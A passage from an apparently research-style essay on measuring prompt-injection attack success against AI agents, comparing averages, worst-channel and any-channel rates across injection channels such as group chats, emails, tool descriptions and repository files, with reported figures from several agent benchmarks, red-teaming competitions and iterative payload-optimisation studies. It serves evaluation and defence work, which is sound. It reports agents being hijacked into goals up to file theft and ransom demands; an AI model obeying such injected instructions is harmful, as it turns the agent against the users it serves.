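High and low success rates can also offset each other within a channel, across the attacker's different goals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five goals (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, which gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom. CAISI considers the average useful but recommends also looking at the rate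 for each goal.

### Splitting and merging channels

The equal-channel mean doesn't depend on the number of cases per channel, but it does depend on where the evaluator draws the line between channels. Splitting group chat into WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack raised the Opus figure from 30.4% to 50.3%. The case-weighted mean stayed at 10.7%, since the cases were the same, and the worst-channel rate stayed at 100%. (If the parts of a split channel have different rates, the worst-channel rate can rise, but it cannot fall.)

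The split did not change the ranking only because all five models scored 100% on every chat app. Splitting local documents would change it. If the evaluator divided them into two channels with the same rates, say text files and spreadsheets, GLM-5 would have the highest equal-channel mean at 51.0%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.7%. With the five published rows, Gemini's mean is higher than GLM-5's.

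This weakness is well known from other benchmarks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) argues that adding a redundant copy of a task should not change a score, but it can change a plain average. The paper proposes Nash averaging, which takes the weights from a game in which one player picks models and an opponent picks the tasks that are hardest for those models. If LivePI's channels are the tasks, the opponent always picks group chat, and every model scores 100%.

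That outcome illustrates two objections to Nash averaging in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). The method may evaluate models on very few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and here it would use 15 of the 169 cases. It also provides no way to give an important task more weight.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a gentler correction. The evaluator first assigns a distance to each pair of tasks based on their similarity. A formula then makes near-duplicates share their weight. Every task keeps some weight, and tasks far from the duplicates are unaffected. If the three chat apps count as near-duplicates, they share roughly one channel's weight and the Opus figure returns to about 30%.

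But the method needs distances as an input, and the distances between injection channels are debatable. The three chat apps look like duplicates because OpenClaw gives their messages the same label. By that standard, email, local documents and Gist are duplicates too, because all three reach the model as tool results. Merging them as well leaves three groups with rates of 100%, 0.7% and 50%, and the Opus mean rises back to 50.2%. An evaluator could also reasonably refuse to merge the chat apps, since an agent that belongs to groups on all three gives outsiders three places to post. The best protection is to fix the list of channels before seeing any results and to publish the rate for each one.

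### What averages do well

Despite these faults, averages distinguish between models that have the same worst-channel rate. On LivePI, that rate is 100% for all five models because of the harness, so it gives a buyer no reason to prefer Opus to Gemini. Both means rank the models in the same order, with Opus lowest, followed by Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Opus ranks first and Kimi second under any choice of positive weights, because each dominates every model ranked below it. One model dominates another if its rate is no higher on any row and lower on at least one. None of the remaining three models, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini, dominates another, and their totals are close (46, 47 and 50 successes). Dropping Gist changed only the order of these three.

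Averages also use all the data, which makes them statistically stable, though the case-weighted mean is more stable than the equal-channel mean. If one of the four repository attacks on Gemini had failed, Gemini's case-weighted mean would have fallen from 29.6% to 29.0%, and it would still have ranked last. Its equal-channel mean would have fallen from 52.4% to 47.4%, moving it from last to third. The equal-channel mean gives the four repository cases as much influence as the 50 emails, so it takes on most of the uncertainty of the smallest row.

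A developer tracking progress between versions of a model has good reason to use an average. If a new version of GPT-5.3-Codex resisted every attack in local documents, its total would fall from 27.2% to 17.2%, while its worst-channel rate would stay at 100%. The OECD handbook accepts unchanged weights when the aim is to see how a fixed set of indicators develops over time. The test cases must also stay the same, or the hidden weights will change between versions.

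However, a fixed test becomes outdated. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and an average over a fixed set of attacks would have recorded the improvement. But when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, the success rate in AgentDojo's workspace environment rose from 11% for the strongest old attack to 81%. A yearly decline in the average is useful evidence that models resist older attacks better, but it doesn't show that they resist new ones.

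Averages make the most sense for untargeted attacks, where the attacker doesn't choose a channel with a particular agent in mind. In a 2026 blog post, Google describes attackers who may plant injections on websites in the hope that some AI system will read them. If an agent meets n(c) such payloads on channel c in a year, the expected number of successes is n(1) × p(m,1) + … + n(K) × p(m,K). Dividing this by the total number of payloads gives a weighted mean, where each channel's weight is its share of the payloads the agent meets, not a value chosen by the test designer.

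The right weights can change the comparison a great deal. An invented agent that belongs to no group chats might meet 90 payloads a year in web tutorials and 10 in emails. At LivePI's rates, the expected number of successful attacks a year would be 0.2 with Opus and 19.2 with Gemini. Gemini is about three times as vulnerable as Opus by the published totals (29.6% and 10.7%), but nearly a hundred times as vulnerable for this agent.

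There is still little evidence about the actual mix. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common injections are in web resources in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. According to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), 51.2% of the injections they confirmed were in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends along with a page. trackr.live cautions against using that figure as a weight. The search started from 3,963 known phrases, and a different list would give a different share. An agent whose browsing tool discards the headers would also never see the injections in them. Both Google and Khodayari and colleagues studied the public web, which is easier to observe than private mailboxes, group chats or an agent's memory, so the weights for an agent that reads all of these are still guesses.

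## Worst-case measures when the attacker picks the channel

A weighted mean describes an attacker who chooses a channel without regard to which ones work. An attacker who can test the model beforehand will favor the channels that work, so describing that attacker requires a worst-case measure. Researchers use "worst case" for several quantities, which can differ by tens of percentage points on the same data.

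### Three meanings of "worst case"

The worst-channel rate is the highest attack success rate among the channels tested. It describes an attacker who picks one channel for a model and uses it in every scenario:

worst-channel rate = the largest of p(m,1), …, p(m,K)

The any-channel rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one tested channel succeeds. It lets the attacker switch channels from one scenario to the next. Let u(m,i) equal 1 if an attack on model m succeeded through any channel in scenario i, and 0 otherwise. Then

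any-channel rate = [u(m,1) + u(m,2) + … + u(m,N)] / N

The simultaneous rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds when the evaluator plants payloads in several channels during the same run. Evaluators can't calculate it from single-channel tests, because the model has more attacker text in its context than in any of those tests.

Suppose an evaluator tests the same ten scenarios on two channels. Attacks through tool outputs succeed in scenarios 1 to 4, and attacks through tool descriptions succeed in scenarios 5 to 7. The channel rates are 40% and 30%, so the mean is 35% and the worst-channel rate is 40%. The any-channel rate is 70%, because attacks succeed through at least one channel in seven of the ten scenarios.

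The evaluator has to keep the result for each scenario, because the two channel rates alone don't determine the any-channel rate. The formula for independent events gives 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 58%, but it assumes that success through outputs is unrelated to success through descriptions. In the example the two sets of successes never overlap, so 58% is too low. If the description attacks had succeeded in scenarios 1 to 3 instead, the any-channel rate would be 40% and 58% would be too high.

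### Why the measures always fall in the same order

If the evaluator tries the same scenarios on every channel, then for any model

mean ≤ worst-channel rate ≤ any-channel rate ≤ sum of the channel rates, capped at 100%

The proof takes three short steps:

1. No average of a set of numbers can exceed the largest of them, so the mean of the channel rates is at most the worst-channel rate.
2. Take the channel with the highest rate. Every scenario in which it succeeds also counts towards the any-channel rate, so the any-channel rate is at least as high.
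3. Add up the successes on all channels. Every scenario that counts towards the any-channel rate appears in this total at least once, and some may appear several times. The any-channel rate is therefore at most the sum of the channel rates, and as a share of scenarios it cannot exceed 100%.

The mean rate equals the worst-channel rate only when all channels have the same rate. The worst-channel rate equals the any-channel rate when attacks through the other channels succeed only in scenarios where an attack through the worst channel also succeeds. The any-channel rate equals the sum of the channel rates when no scenario has successful attacks through more than one channel, as in the example.

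These bounds can be far apart. In AgentDojo's travel environment, Sakib and colleagues attacked GPT-4o in 35 scenarios on each channel and succeeded in 16 through outputs and 18 through descriptions. With only the channel rates, the any-channel rate could be anywhere from 51.4%, if every scenario where outputs worked was also one where descriptions worked, to 97.1% (34 of 35), if no scenario was vulnerable to both.

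For the same reason, the any-channel rate can rank two models in the opposite order from every channel in their profiles. Call the model in the ten-scenario example A. Suppose attacks on model B succeed in scenarios 1 to 5 through outputs and 1 to 4 through descriptions, for rates of 50% and 40%. A dominates B because its rate is lower on both channels. But B's any-channel rate is 50%, compared with 70% for A. B is therefore safer than A only against an attacker who can choose the channel for each scenario.

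### Matching the measure to the attacker's knowledge

Each measure assumes a different amount of knowledge about the target.

| The attacker knows | The attacker's choice | Measure | Ten-scenario example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A random channel | Equal-channel mean | 35% |
| The model | Its weakest channel, every time | Worst-channel rate | 40% |
| The model and the scenario | The best channel in each scenario | Any-channel rate | 70% |

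Sakib and colleagues' results on 13 models give a rough estimate of how much knowing the better channel helps an attacker. An attacker who picked one of the two channels at random would succeed 34.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for one who always knew the better channel for each combination of model and environment. The held-out test showed that an attacker can get most of that gain by predicting the better channel.

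The 46.5% falls between the worst-channel rate and the any-channel rate because the attacker may switch channels between environments but not between scenarios within one. Switching adds little for GPT-4o. Tool outputs are its more vulnerable channel overall, with an average rate of 53.3% over the four environments. Using descriptions in travel, the only environment where they worked better, raises the average to 54.7%.

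A scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker always knows the goal, so any attacker can get some of the advantage of choosing the channel by scenario. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *Where You Inject Matters*. They placed identical payloads in 36 locations, such as emails, calendar entries and files in a code repository, and tested eight models. They reported success rates only among payloads the agent had read, so their figures measure a(m,c) rather than p(m,c).

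Guo and colleagues list attack success rates against GPT-5.4 for seven goals in four kinds of repository file. The average over all goals and files is 15.0%, but an attacker who always used the README, the best of the four, would average 26.0%. For one goal, the README never worked, while ordinary code files worked 10% of the time. Choosing the best file for each goal raises the average only to 27.7%, so in this case nearly all the benefit comes from knowing which file works best against the model overall.

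Knowing the scenario sometimes gives an attacker no advantage. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* calculates how much an attacker would gain by choosing the best wording for each category of scenario. The gain was zero because one wording was at least as good as the others in every category.

Random variation makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. Suppose an attack in some scenario succeeds half the time through either of two channels. An attacker who must pick one channel succeeds 50% of the time, but an evaluator who runs each channel once will see at least one success 75% of the time. With one trial per scenario and channel, the any-channel rate describes an attacker who gets a try on every channel and overstates the success of an attacker who gets only one.

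For an attacker who gets a single try, an evaluator can run each combination of scenario and channel several times and estimate its success rate. The right measure is the highest rate in each scenario, averaged over scenarios. It equals the any-channel rate when each combination has one trial, or when the model always behaves the same way.

### Payloads in several channels at once

An attacker who can write to several channels can use them at the same time. The success rate of these combined attacks, called the simultaneous rate, is not the same as the any-channel rate. The ordering proof does not cover the simultaneous rate, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

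Several payloads may be more effective together than separately. An agent that never calls a poisoned tool will still read its description, so planting payloads in both the description and the tool's output raises exposure. A model that doesn't follow an instruction in an email may follow it after reading the same instruction in a shared document. In the ten-scenario example, two payloads together might succeed in scenario 8, where each failed alone.

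Multiple payloads may also interfere with one another. A model that recognises one as an attack may become suspicious of the rest, and a filter that scans the context has more chances to catch something. How often this happens probably depends on how the model fails to comply. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the payloads it read but did not carry out, and openly refused 0.7%. GPT-5.4 openly refused 33.2% of its own. A second payload therefore seems more likely to backfire against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-4o, although they did not test this.

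There is little direct evidence on how much a prompt-injection attacker gains from using several sources at once. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* calculates a 75% success rate for an attacker who plants the payload in every tool output, but the calculation is based on attacks with a single payload. The figure would be too low if the payloads reinforced one another. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which presents an automated tool for finding injections, varies the number of compromised sources and the number of planted instructions separately. That design could settle the question, but the paper used it to measure how many injections the tool finds, not how much a second source helps the attacker.

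### The precedent in image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same choice of measures some years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Defences usually targeted one type of alteration, such as a tiny change to every pixel, a larger change to a few pixels, or a small rotation. A classifier that resisted one type often failed on another.

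Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two error rates for a model that faces several types of perturbation. The first is the average of the error rates for each type. The second is the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image, which corresponds to the any-channel rate. They considered the average useful for showing trade-offs between types but thought the second rate more appropriate for security.

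*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reports every classifier's accuracy under each type of attack, meaning the share of images it still labels correctly. It also reports "union accuracy", the share of images the classifier labels correctly under every type of attack. The average across attack types can be calculated from the per-type figures.

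| Classifier | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh: photos, trained against one type | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh: photos, trained against the worse of two types | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Maini: digits, trained against all three types | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| Maini: digits, trained against the worst of three types | 55.2% | 42.1% |

The two classifiers from Maini and colleagues have almost the same average, but one resists the union of attacks on 7 percentage points more of the images. The average alone would make them look equally good.

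In other cases the choice between measures hardly matters. Maini and colleagues' best classifier for photos had accuracies of 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% against the three attack types and 47.0% against their union. Only about one image in a hundred was classified correctly under the most damaging type but misclassified under another. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in their best classifiers, with most images vulnerable either to every type or to none. If agent scenarios follow this pattern, the any-channel rate will be close to the worst-channel rate, and the independence formula will overstate it.

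Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two attack types in one image, weakening each so that the total stays within the limit. Combining small pixel changes with rotation cut accuracy on digits from 83.8% against the union to 62.6%, and on photos from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining two kinds of pixel change cut accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, a contrast their theoretical results had predicted. So a classifier can resist each attack separately and still be vulnerable to a mixture, but the size of the effect depends on the attacks in the mixture. The analogy with injection is loose, since an attacker who plants a second payload doesn't have to weaken the first.

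Croce and Hein (2020) turned the union measure into a standard test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attack algorithms on each image and counts a success if any of them works. For all but one of 49 published classifiers, it found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

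The results show why Croce and Hein wanted a varied set of attacks. One classifier labelled 89.48% of images correctly under the first of the four algorithms and none under two of the others. An average over the algorithms would have put its accuracy at about 31%. Another classifier was 20.44% accurate against the most effective single attack and 18.50% accurate against the ensemble, because different algorithms had succeeded on different images. For classifiers with a random component, they averaged each attack over five runs before picking the most effective attack for each image, which avoids counting a single lucky run as a success.

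Later researchers kept the union measure but no longer treated it as the only way to describe the worst case. *RAMP* (2024) still uses union accuracy as its main metric for robustness to several types of pixel change. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) gives three options. An evaluator can take the expected error if they know how often attackers use each attack, or the largest error if they don't. They can also keep the whole list of errors and set a separate limit for each, which amounts to judging a model by its channel profile.

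The largest error in that framework corresponds to the worst-channel rate, because the attacker must use the same attack on every image in the test set. Dai and colleagues also divided a classifier's accuracy on each attack by the best accuracy of any classifier trained specifically against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as that specialist, so classifiers don't lose points just because an attack is hard to resist.

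One study tested 16 defended classifiers against 180 attacks, made up of nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth on the average. In a separate experiment, longer training generally raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and a developer who tracked only the average would have missed this decline. The drop came mostly from one attack type, elastic distortion of the image.

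The precedent supports publishing the average and a worst-case measure together, but the any-channel rate depends on stronger assumptions about the attacker than union accuracy does for images. An image attacker has the image, and AutoAttack assumes they can also test alterations on the classifier before submitting one. But someone who plants text in a web page usually doesn't know which user's agent will read it or what that user will have asked for.

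### Reach, knowledge and motive

The argument for worst-case measures assumes that the attacker can reach every channel, knows which one is weak, and cares only about success. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the measures depend on them to different degrees.

The worst-channel rate requires only that the attacker can reach the weakest channel. If different attackers control different channels, the rate applies to those who can reach the weakest one. For a particular attacker, the evaluator should take the maximum over the channels that attacker can write to. For example, if an attacker can only send emails to a user of Gemini-3-Flash, the relevant rate is the 8.8% for tool outputs, not the 74.6% for tool descriptions. The any-channel rate requires an attacker who can reach whichever channel is weak in each scenario, and the simultaneous rate requires one who can write to all channels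 at once.

Some evaluators limit where payloads can appear in the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Gray Swan on 85 recorded agent sessions. Gray Swan placed payloads only where any malicious actor could reasonably put them and where there was room for text of any length. A worst case over these locations applies to outsiders in general, but it leaves out insiders and short fields such as the memo line of a bank transfer.

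The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is easier to satisfy for the model than for the scenario. Anyone can buy access to most commercial models and test attacks on them, although the results may not carry over if the target uses a different harness. Without such tests, attackers can easily guess wrong. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose promising locations for a payload and compared its choices with a simple ranking of locations by past success rate. On tool-use tasks with one attempt, attacks succeeded 42% of the time using GPT-5.4's choices and 53% using the ranking. The two methods did about equally well on coding tasks, and GPT-5.4 was sometimes better on office workflows.

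With two channels, we can describe partial knowledge exactly. If the attacker picks the weaker channel with probability g, then

success rate = g × (higher rate) + (1 − g) × (lower rate)

The attacker's expected success rate is the equal-channel mean at g = 1/2 and the worst-channel rate at g = 1. Against Gemini-3-Flash, an attacker who picks the more vulnerable channel four times out of five (g = 0.8) succeeds 61.4% of the time. One who always picks the wrong channel (g = 0) succeeds 8.8% of the time, much less often than one who chooses at random.

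Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they varied the user and model names that the payload assumed. A neutral payload succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. Using the right name for both raised this to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. They also measured how much an attacker gains by choosing among wordings, rather than channels, for each task. An attacker who could use the most effective of four wordings for each task succeeded about 10% more often than with the best single wording.

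Knowing the scenario also helps the attacker put the payload where the agent will read it. *MobileProbe* (2026) tested three agents that operate phone apps. When the injection points came from a different agent's path through the same task, the agents missed the payload in 12.0%, 10.8% and 15.7% of cases. When the points came from the agent's own earlier path, these rates fell to 4.8%, 3.6% and 6.0%. Some misses remained because the same agent can take a different path on the next run.

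Exposure can change which channel is weakest. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro often obeyed payloads in README and TODO files once it had read them, but it opened those files in under 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. A worst case based on a(m,c) could therefore identify README or TODO files as the weakest channel, even though the model rarely opens them. For an attacker who plants text and waits, the worst case has to be the maximum of p(m,c), which includes exposure.

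The assumption that attackers value only success is the least realistic. An attacker may prefer a channel with a lower success rate because it is cheaper to use or harder to trace. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker with extra reward for attacks that left the user's task intact and for text that looked coherent and authoritative. If channels also differ in how easily attackers can reach them or how much damage an attack can do, the measure needs weights, which a plain maximum does not have.

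### Ties at the top

In practice, people most often complain that the maximum saturates, as in the five-way tie on Zhao and colleagues' LivePI benchmark. The any-channel rate can only be higher, so it saturates even sooner. Dividing by the best achievable result, as Dai and colleagues do, wouldn't help because no model resisted any of the group-chat attacks, so the calculation would divide zero by zero.

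A better remedy is to compare the next-worst channel after a tie. The evaluator sorts each model's rates from highest to lowest, which gives its ordered profile. The model with the lower first entry ranks as safer. If the first entries are equal, the second entries decide, and so on down the list. Applied to LivePI's five published rows, this gives a complete ranking:

| | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
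|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 0% |

Opus and Kimi keep the places they had under both averages. Gemini moves from last to third because its third-worst rate is lower than those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5. Its lead over GPT-5.3-Codex comes from two of the 50 attacks in local documents, which is too small a difference to rely on.

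If one model dominates another, it still does so after the evaluator sorts both lists, so the ordered profile always ranks it as safer. The plain maximum can leave the two models tied.

This ranking has its own weaknesses. If two models have the same highest rate, splitting one channel into two with the same rates can change their order, because it adds a different number to each model's list. Ties are also rare except at 0% and 100%, and without a tie the highest rate alone determines the order. A model with rates of 51% and 5% therefore ranks below one with rates of 50% and 50%, which few buyers would accept. An evaluator can treat small differences as ties, but then has to say how small, and a chain of near-ties can connect two models that are clearly different.

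That example illustrates a wider objection, that the maximum ignores every channel but one. Ignoring the others is correct when the attacker knows the model and can reach its weakest channel. In Sakib and colleagues' tests of defences, repeating the user's request helped only on tool outputs, so it would not have hindered an attacker with access to tool descriptions.

The objection is stronger for a developer, who needs to know how vulnerable a model remains after the weakest channel is fixed. The ordered profile shows this. If OpenClaw's developers stopped every group-chat attack, the worst-channel rate would fall to 50% for Opus and stay at 100% for the other four models. If they also stopped the repository attack, the rate would fall to 2% for Opus and 50% for GLM-5.

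### Channels nobody tested

The maximum over two channels doesn't measure a model's vulnerability on a third. Testing only tool outputs would have missed how vulnerable GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash were, and testing only tool outputs and descriptions may likewise miss a model that is vulnerable to injections in memory or retrieved documents.

Adding a channel can never lower the worst-channel rate or the any-channel rate, though it can move an average in either direction. The worst case among the tested channels is therefore a lower bound on the worst case across all channels. Against Gemini-3-Flash, an attacker who knows the model and can write tool descriptions succeeds in at least 74.6% of scenarios like those tested. "At least" allows for untested channels and for stronger attacks through the same channel, but not for chance, which can push the highest of several measured rates above the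 true maximum.

Image-classification researchers came to report their results this way. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 defended classifiers and lists their accuracy under AutoAttack next to their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Readers can then see when someone has found a more effective attack than AutoAttack.

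A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. It can also mislead in comparisons between models. If one model is vulnerable in at least 40% of scenarios and another in at least 30%, the second may still be more vulnerable, because the evaluator may have missed its worst channel. The comparison is more likely to mislead when the attack suits one model better than the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained against Claude models. A lower rate for another company's model could mean that it resists injections better, or only that the attacker had not learned how to attack it.

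## How attack effort and sample size distort the worst-case estimate

The attack success rate measured on the worst channel can be too low or too high. If the attacks on a channel are weak, its measured rate is too low, and the evaluator may pick the wrong channel as the worst. If each channel has only a few dozen cases, chance raises some rates and lowers others, and the highest is usually one that chance raised. Running more cases fixes only the second problem, because thousands of weak attacks give a precise estimate only of how often weak attacks succeed.

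### Success within k attempts

The attempt budget is the number of tries, or the amount of attack optimisation, that an evaluator allows per scenario and channel. Suppose a single attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability q(i), and attempts don't affect one another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − q(i))^k, so the expected share of scenarios with at least one success is

success within k = the average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − q(i))^k

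The share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds equals the ordinary attack success rate when k = 1. For larger k, it also depends on how successes are spread across scenarios. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success in every scenario, the share rises from 50% with one attempt to 87.5% with three. If the attack always works in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the share stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts. Putting the average rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives only an upper limit on this share.

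For its January 2025 post on agent hijacking, CAISI repeated each attack from its five-goal test 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. Fewer than one in a billion would have done so if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two tests can also have the same single-attempt success rate but differ in how success is spread across prompts. They studied jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of one attempt, except at the highest settings, but it made the success probabilities of individual prompts vary much more.

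The worst channel can therefore depend on k, the number of attempts. In an invented example, an attempt through tool outputs has a 30% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks through tool descriptions always work in 40% of scenarios and never work in the rest. Tool descriptions are the worse channel with one attempt (40% against 30%), but tool outputs are worse with three (66% against 40%). The three-attempt comparison is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending a new email every day.

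### Unequal attempt budgets

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, report success rates for one and three attempts on seven models. Their attacks ask for something close to the legitimate answer, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. They prepared three instructions for each sample before testing, gave every model the same ones and never adapted them. The table shows the attacks that aim at an incorrect answer or action. The instruction sits in a document the model has retrieved in the document tests, and in the output of one of the agent's tools in the AgentDojo tests.

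| | Documents, 1 attempt | Documents, 3 attempts | AgentDojo, 1 attempt | AgentDojo, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9% | 33.0% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 36.2% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 17.8% | 36.7% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
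| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.1% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Suppose an evaluator had allowed one attempt on documents and three on tool outputs. Kimi K3 would have scored 16.4% on both, and the two channels would have looked equally vulnerable. With equal budgets, the document rate is more than twice the tool-output rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol the same mistake would create a gap, with 15.9% for documents and 32.4% for tool outputs, although the two rates are close at either budget. (The tasks and some of the success checks also differ between the two settings, so even the equal-budget gaps are not purely due to the channel.)

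Unequal attack budgets also distort comparisons between models. At equal budgets, Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on documents is about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it looks higher when Opus 5 is measured after three attempts (19.2%) and Sol after one (15.9%).

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the two numbers measure different things.

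Results from equal numbers of attempts are still not comparable if the attacks differ. Gong and colleagues also ran conventional attacks, whose goals had little to do with the user's request. On documents, three conventional attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.4% of samples, while a single attempt to make the model answer incorrectly succeeded 15.9% of the time. For all seven models, one incorrect-answer attempt succeeded more often than three conventional ones. This does not mean that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by switching to the incorrect-answer method, since those attacks changed the goal as well as the wording.

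Even with equal attack budgets, some differences between models are too small to rank them. When injections came through documents, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest success rate for attacks aimed at harmful outcomes, 4.1% against 4.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but that gap is about three of 1,399 samples. Gemini had the lowest rate for attacks aimed at incorrect outcomes, and only that lead is large enough to take seriously.

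### How much work goes into each attempt

An attempt can be a stock phrase or the product of a long search. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a program that diagnoses why a payload failed and has a language model revise it. They ran it against four models on 248 InjecAgent cases each, 992 in all, with up to ten rounds for each disguise, and counted 635 successes (64.0%). An evaluator who had stopped at the starting (seed) attack would have reported 19 (1.9%).

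The 635 successes appear to include data-theft cases in which the agent looked up the data but never sent it, because the counts match the published lookup rates almost exactly. If we require the agent to send the data too, 577 successes remain, or 58.2%. That correction is small compared with the gap between 1.9% and 64.0%.

The same program improved the attacks much less on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's own hand-written attacks succeeded in 443 of 2,040 cases (21.7%), and revision raised the total to 633 (31.0%). The final rate was about 1.4 times the starting rate on AgentDojo and about 33 times on InjecAgent, so no standard correction can turn a weak-attack rate into a strong-attack rate.

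Stopping early would also have favoured some models over others. On InjecAgent, successful attacks took an average of 6.2 rounds against GLM-5.1 and 1.6 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A budget of two or three rounds would have made GLM-5.1 look much safer without doing the same for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) shows how hard it can be to infer attack effort from a published success rate. The team used a search in which one model writes payloads, another scores them, and the best ones go on to the next round. They ran the search four times against GPT-5 and tested each result six times in each of 80 scenarios. Payloads meant to work across many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but in 30.0% of the scenarios at least one attack succeeded.

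The paper describes the 30.0% as success within four attempts, but the figure must also count the repeated tests, up to 24 per scenario. Four single tries at 4.7% can succeed in at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of scenarios, even if every success falls in a different one. Payloads generated by the search for one scenario at a time had nearly the same average success rate, 4.5%, but succeeded at least once in only about 14% of scenarios.

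The measured success rate also depends on which model writes the payloads. When the team replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the writer and kept everything else the same, the average success rate of the general-purpose payloads against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Evaluators comparing channels should therefore use the same writer and the same number of tries for each channel.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

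Large public competitions provide more effort than any single team can, but nobody controls how the participants direct it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are successes divided by all attempts, including every draft that a participant tried and abandoned. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

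Dividing by scenarios changes the result far more. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5% is the success rate of a typical single attempt, while the 35.1% is the share of scenarios broken at least once across about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts, so the two models' scenario figures come from different numbers of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace until the end, so more attempts would probably have raised the 35.1%.

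CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports as a key finding that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. That is a very weak claim at this scale, because a model that resisted 999 of every 1,000 independent attempts would still almost certainly fail at least once in 12,000 attempts.

### The highest of several noisy rates

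Chance raises the worst-case estimate on average, whereas weak attacks lower it. Suppose the true success rate is 10% on each of five channels, and the evaluator runs 50 independent cases on each. Each measured rate is correct on average, but the highest of the five averages 15.1%.

To get this figure, let F(x) be the probability that one channel produces at most x successes. The probability that all five channels produce at most x is F(x)^5. The expected highest count is the sum of 1 − F(x)^5 over x = 0, 1, 2, …, 49, which comes to 7.5 successes out of 50.

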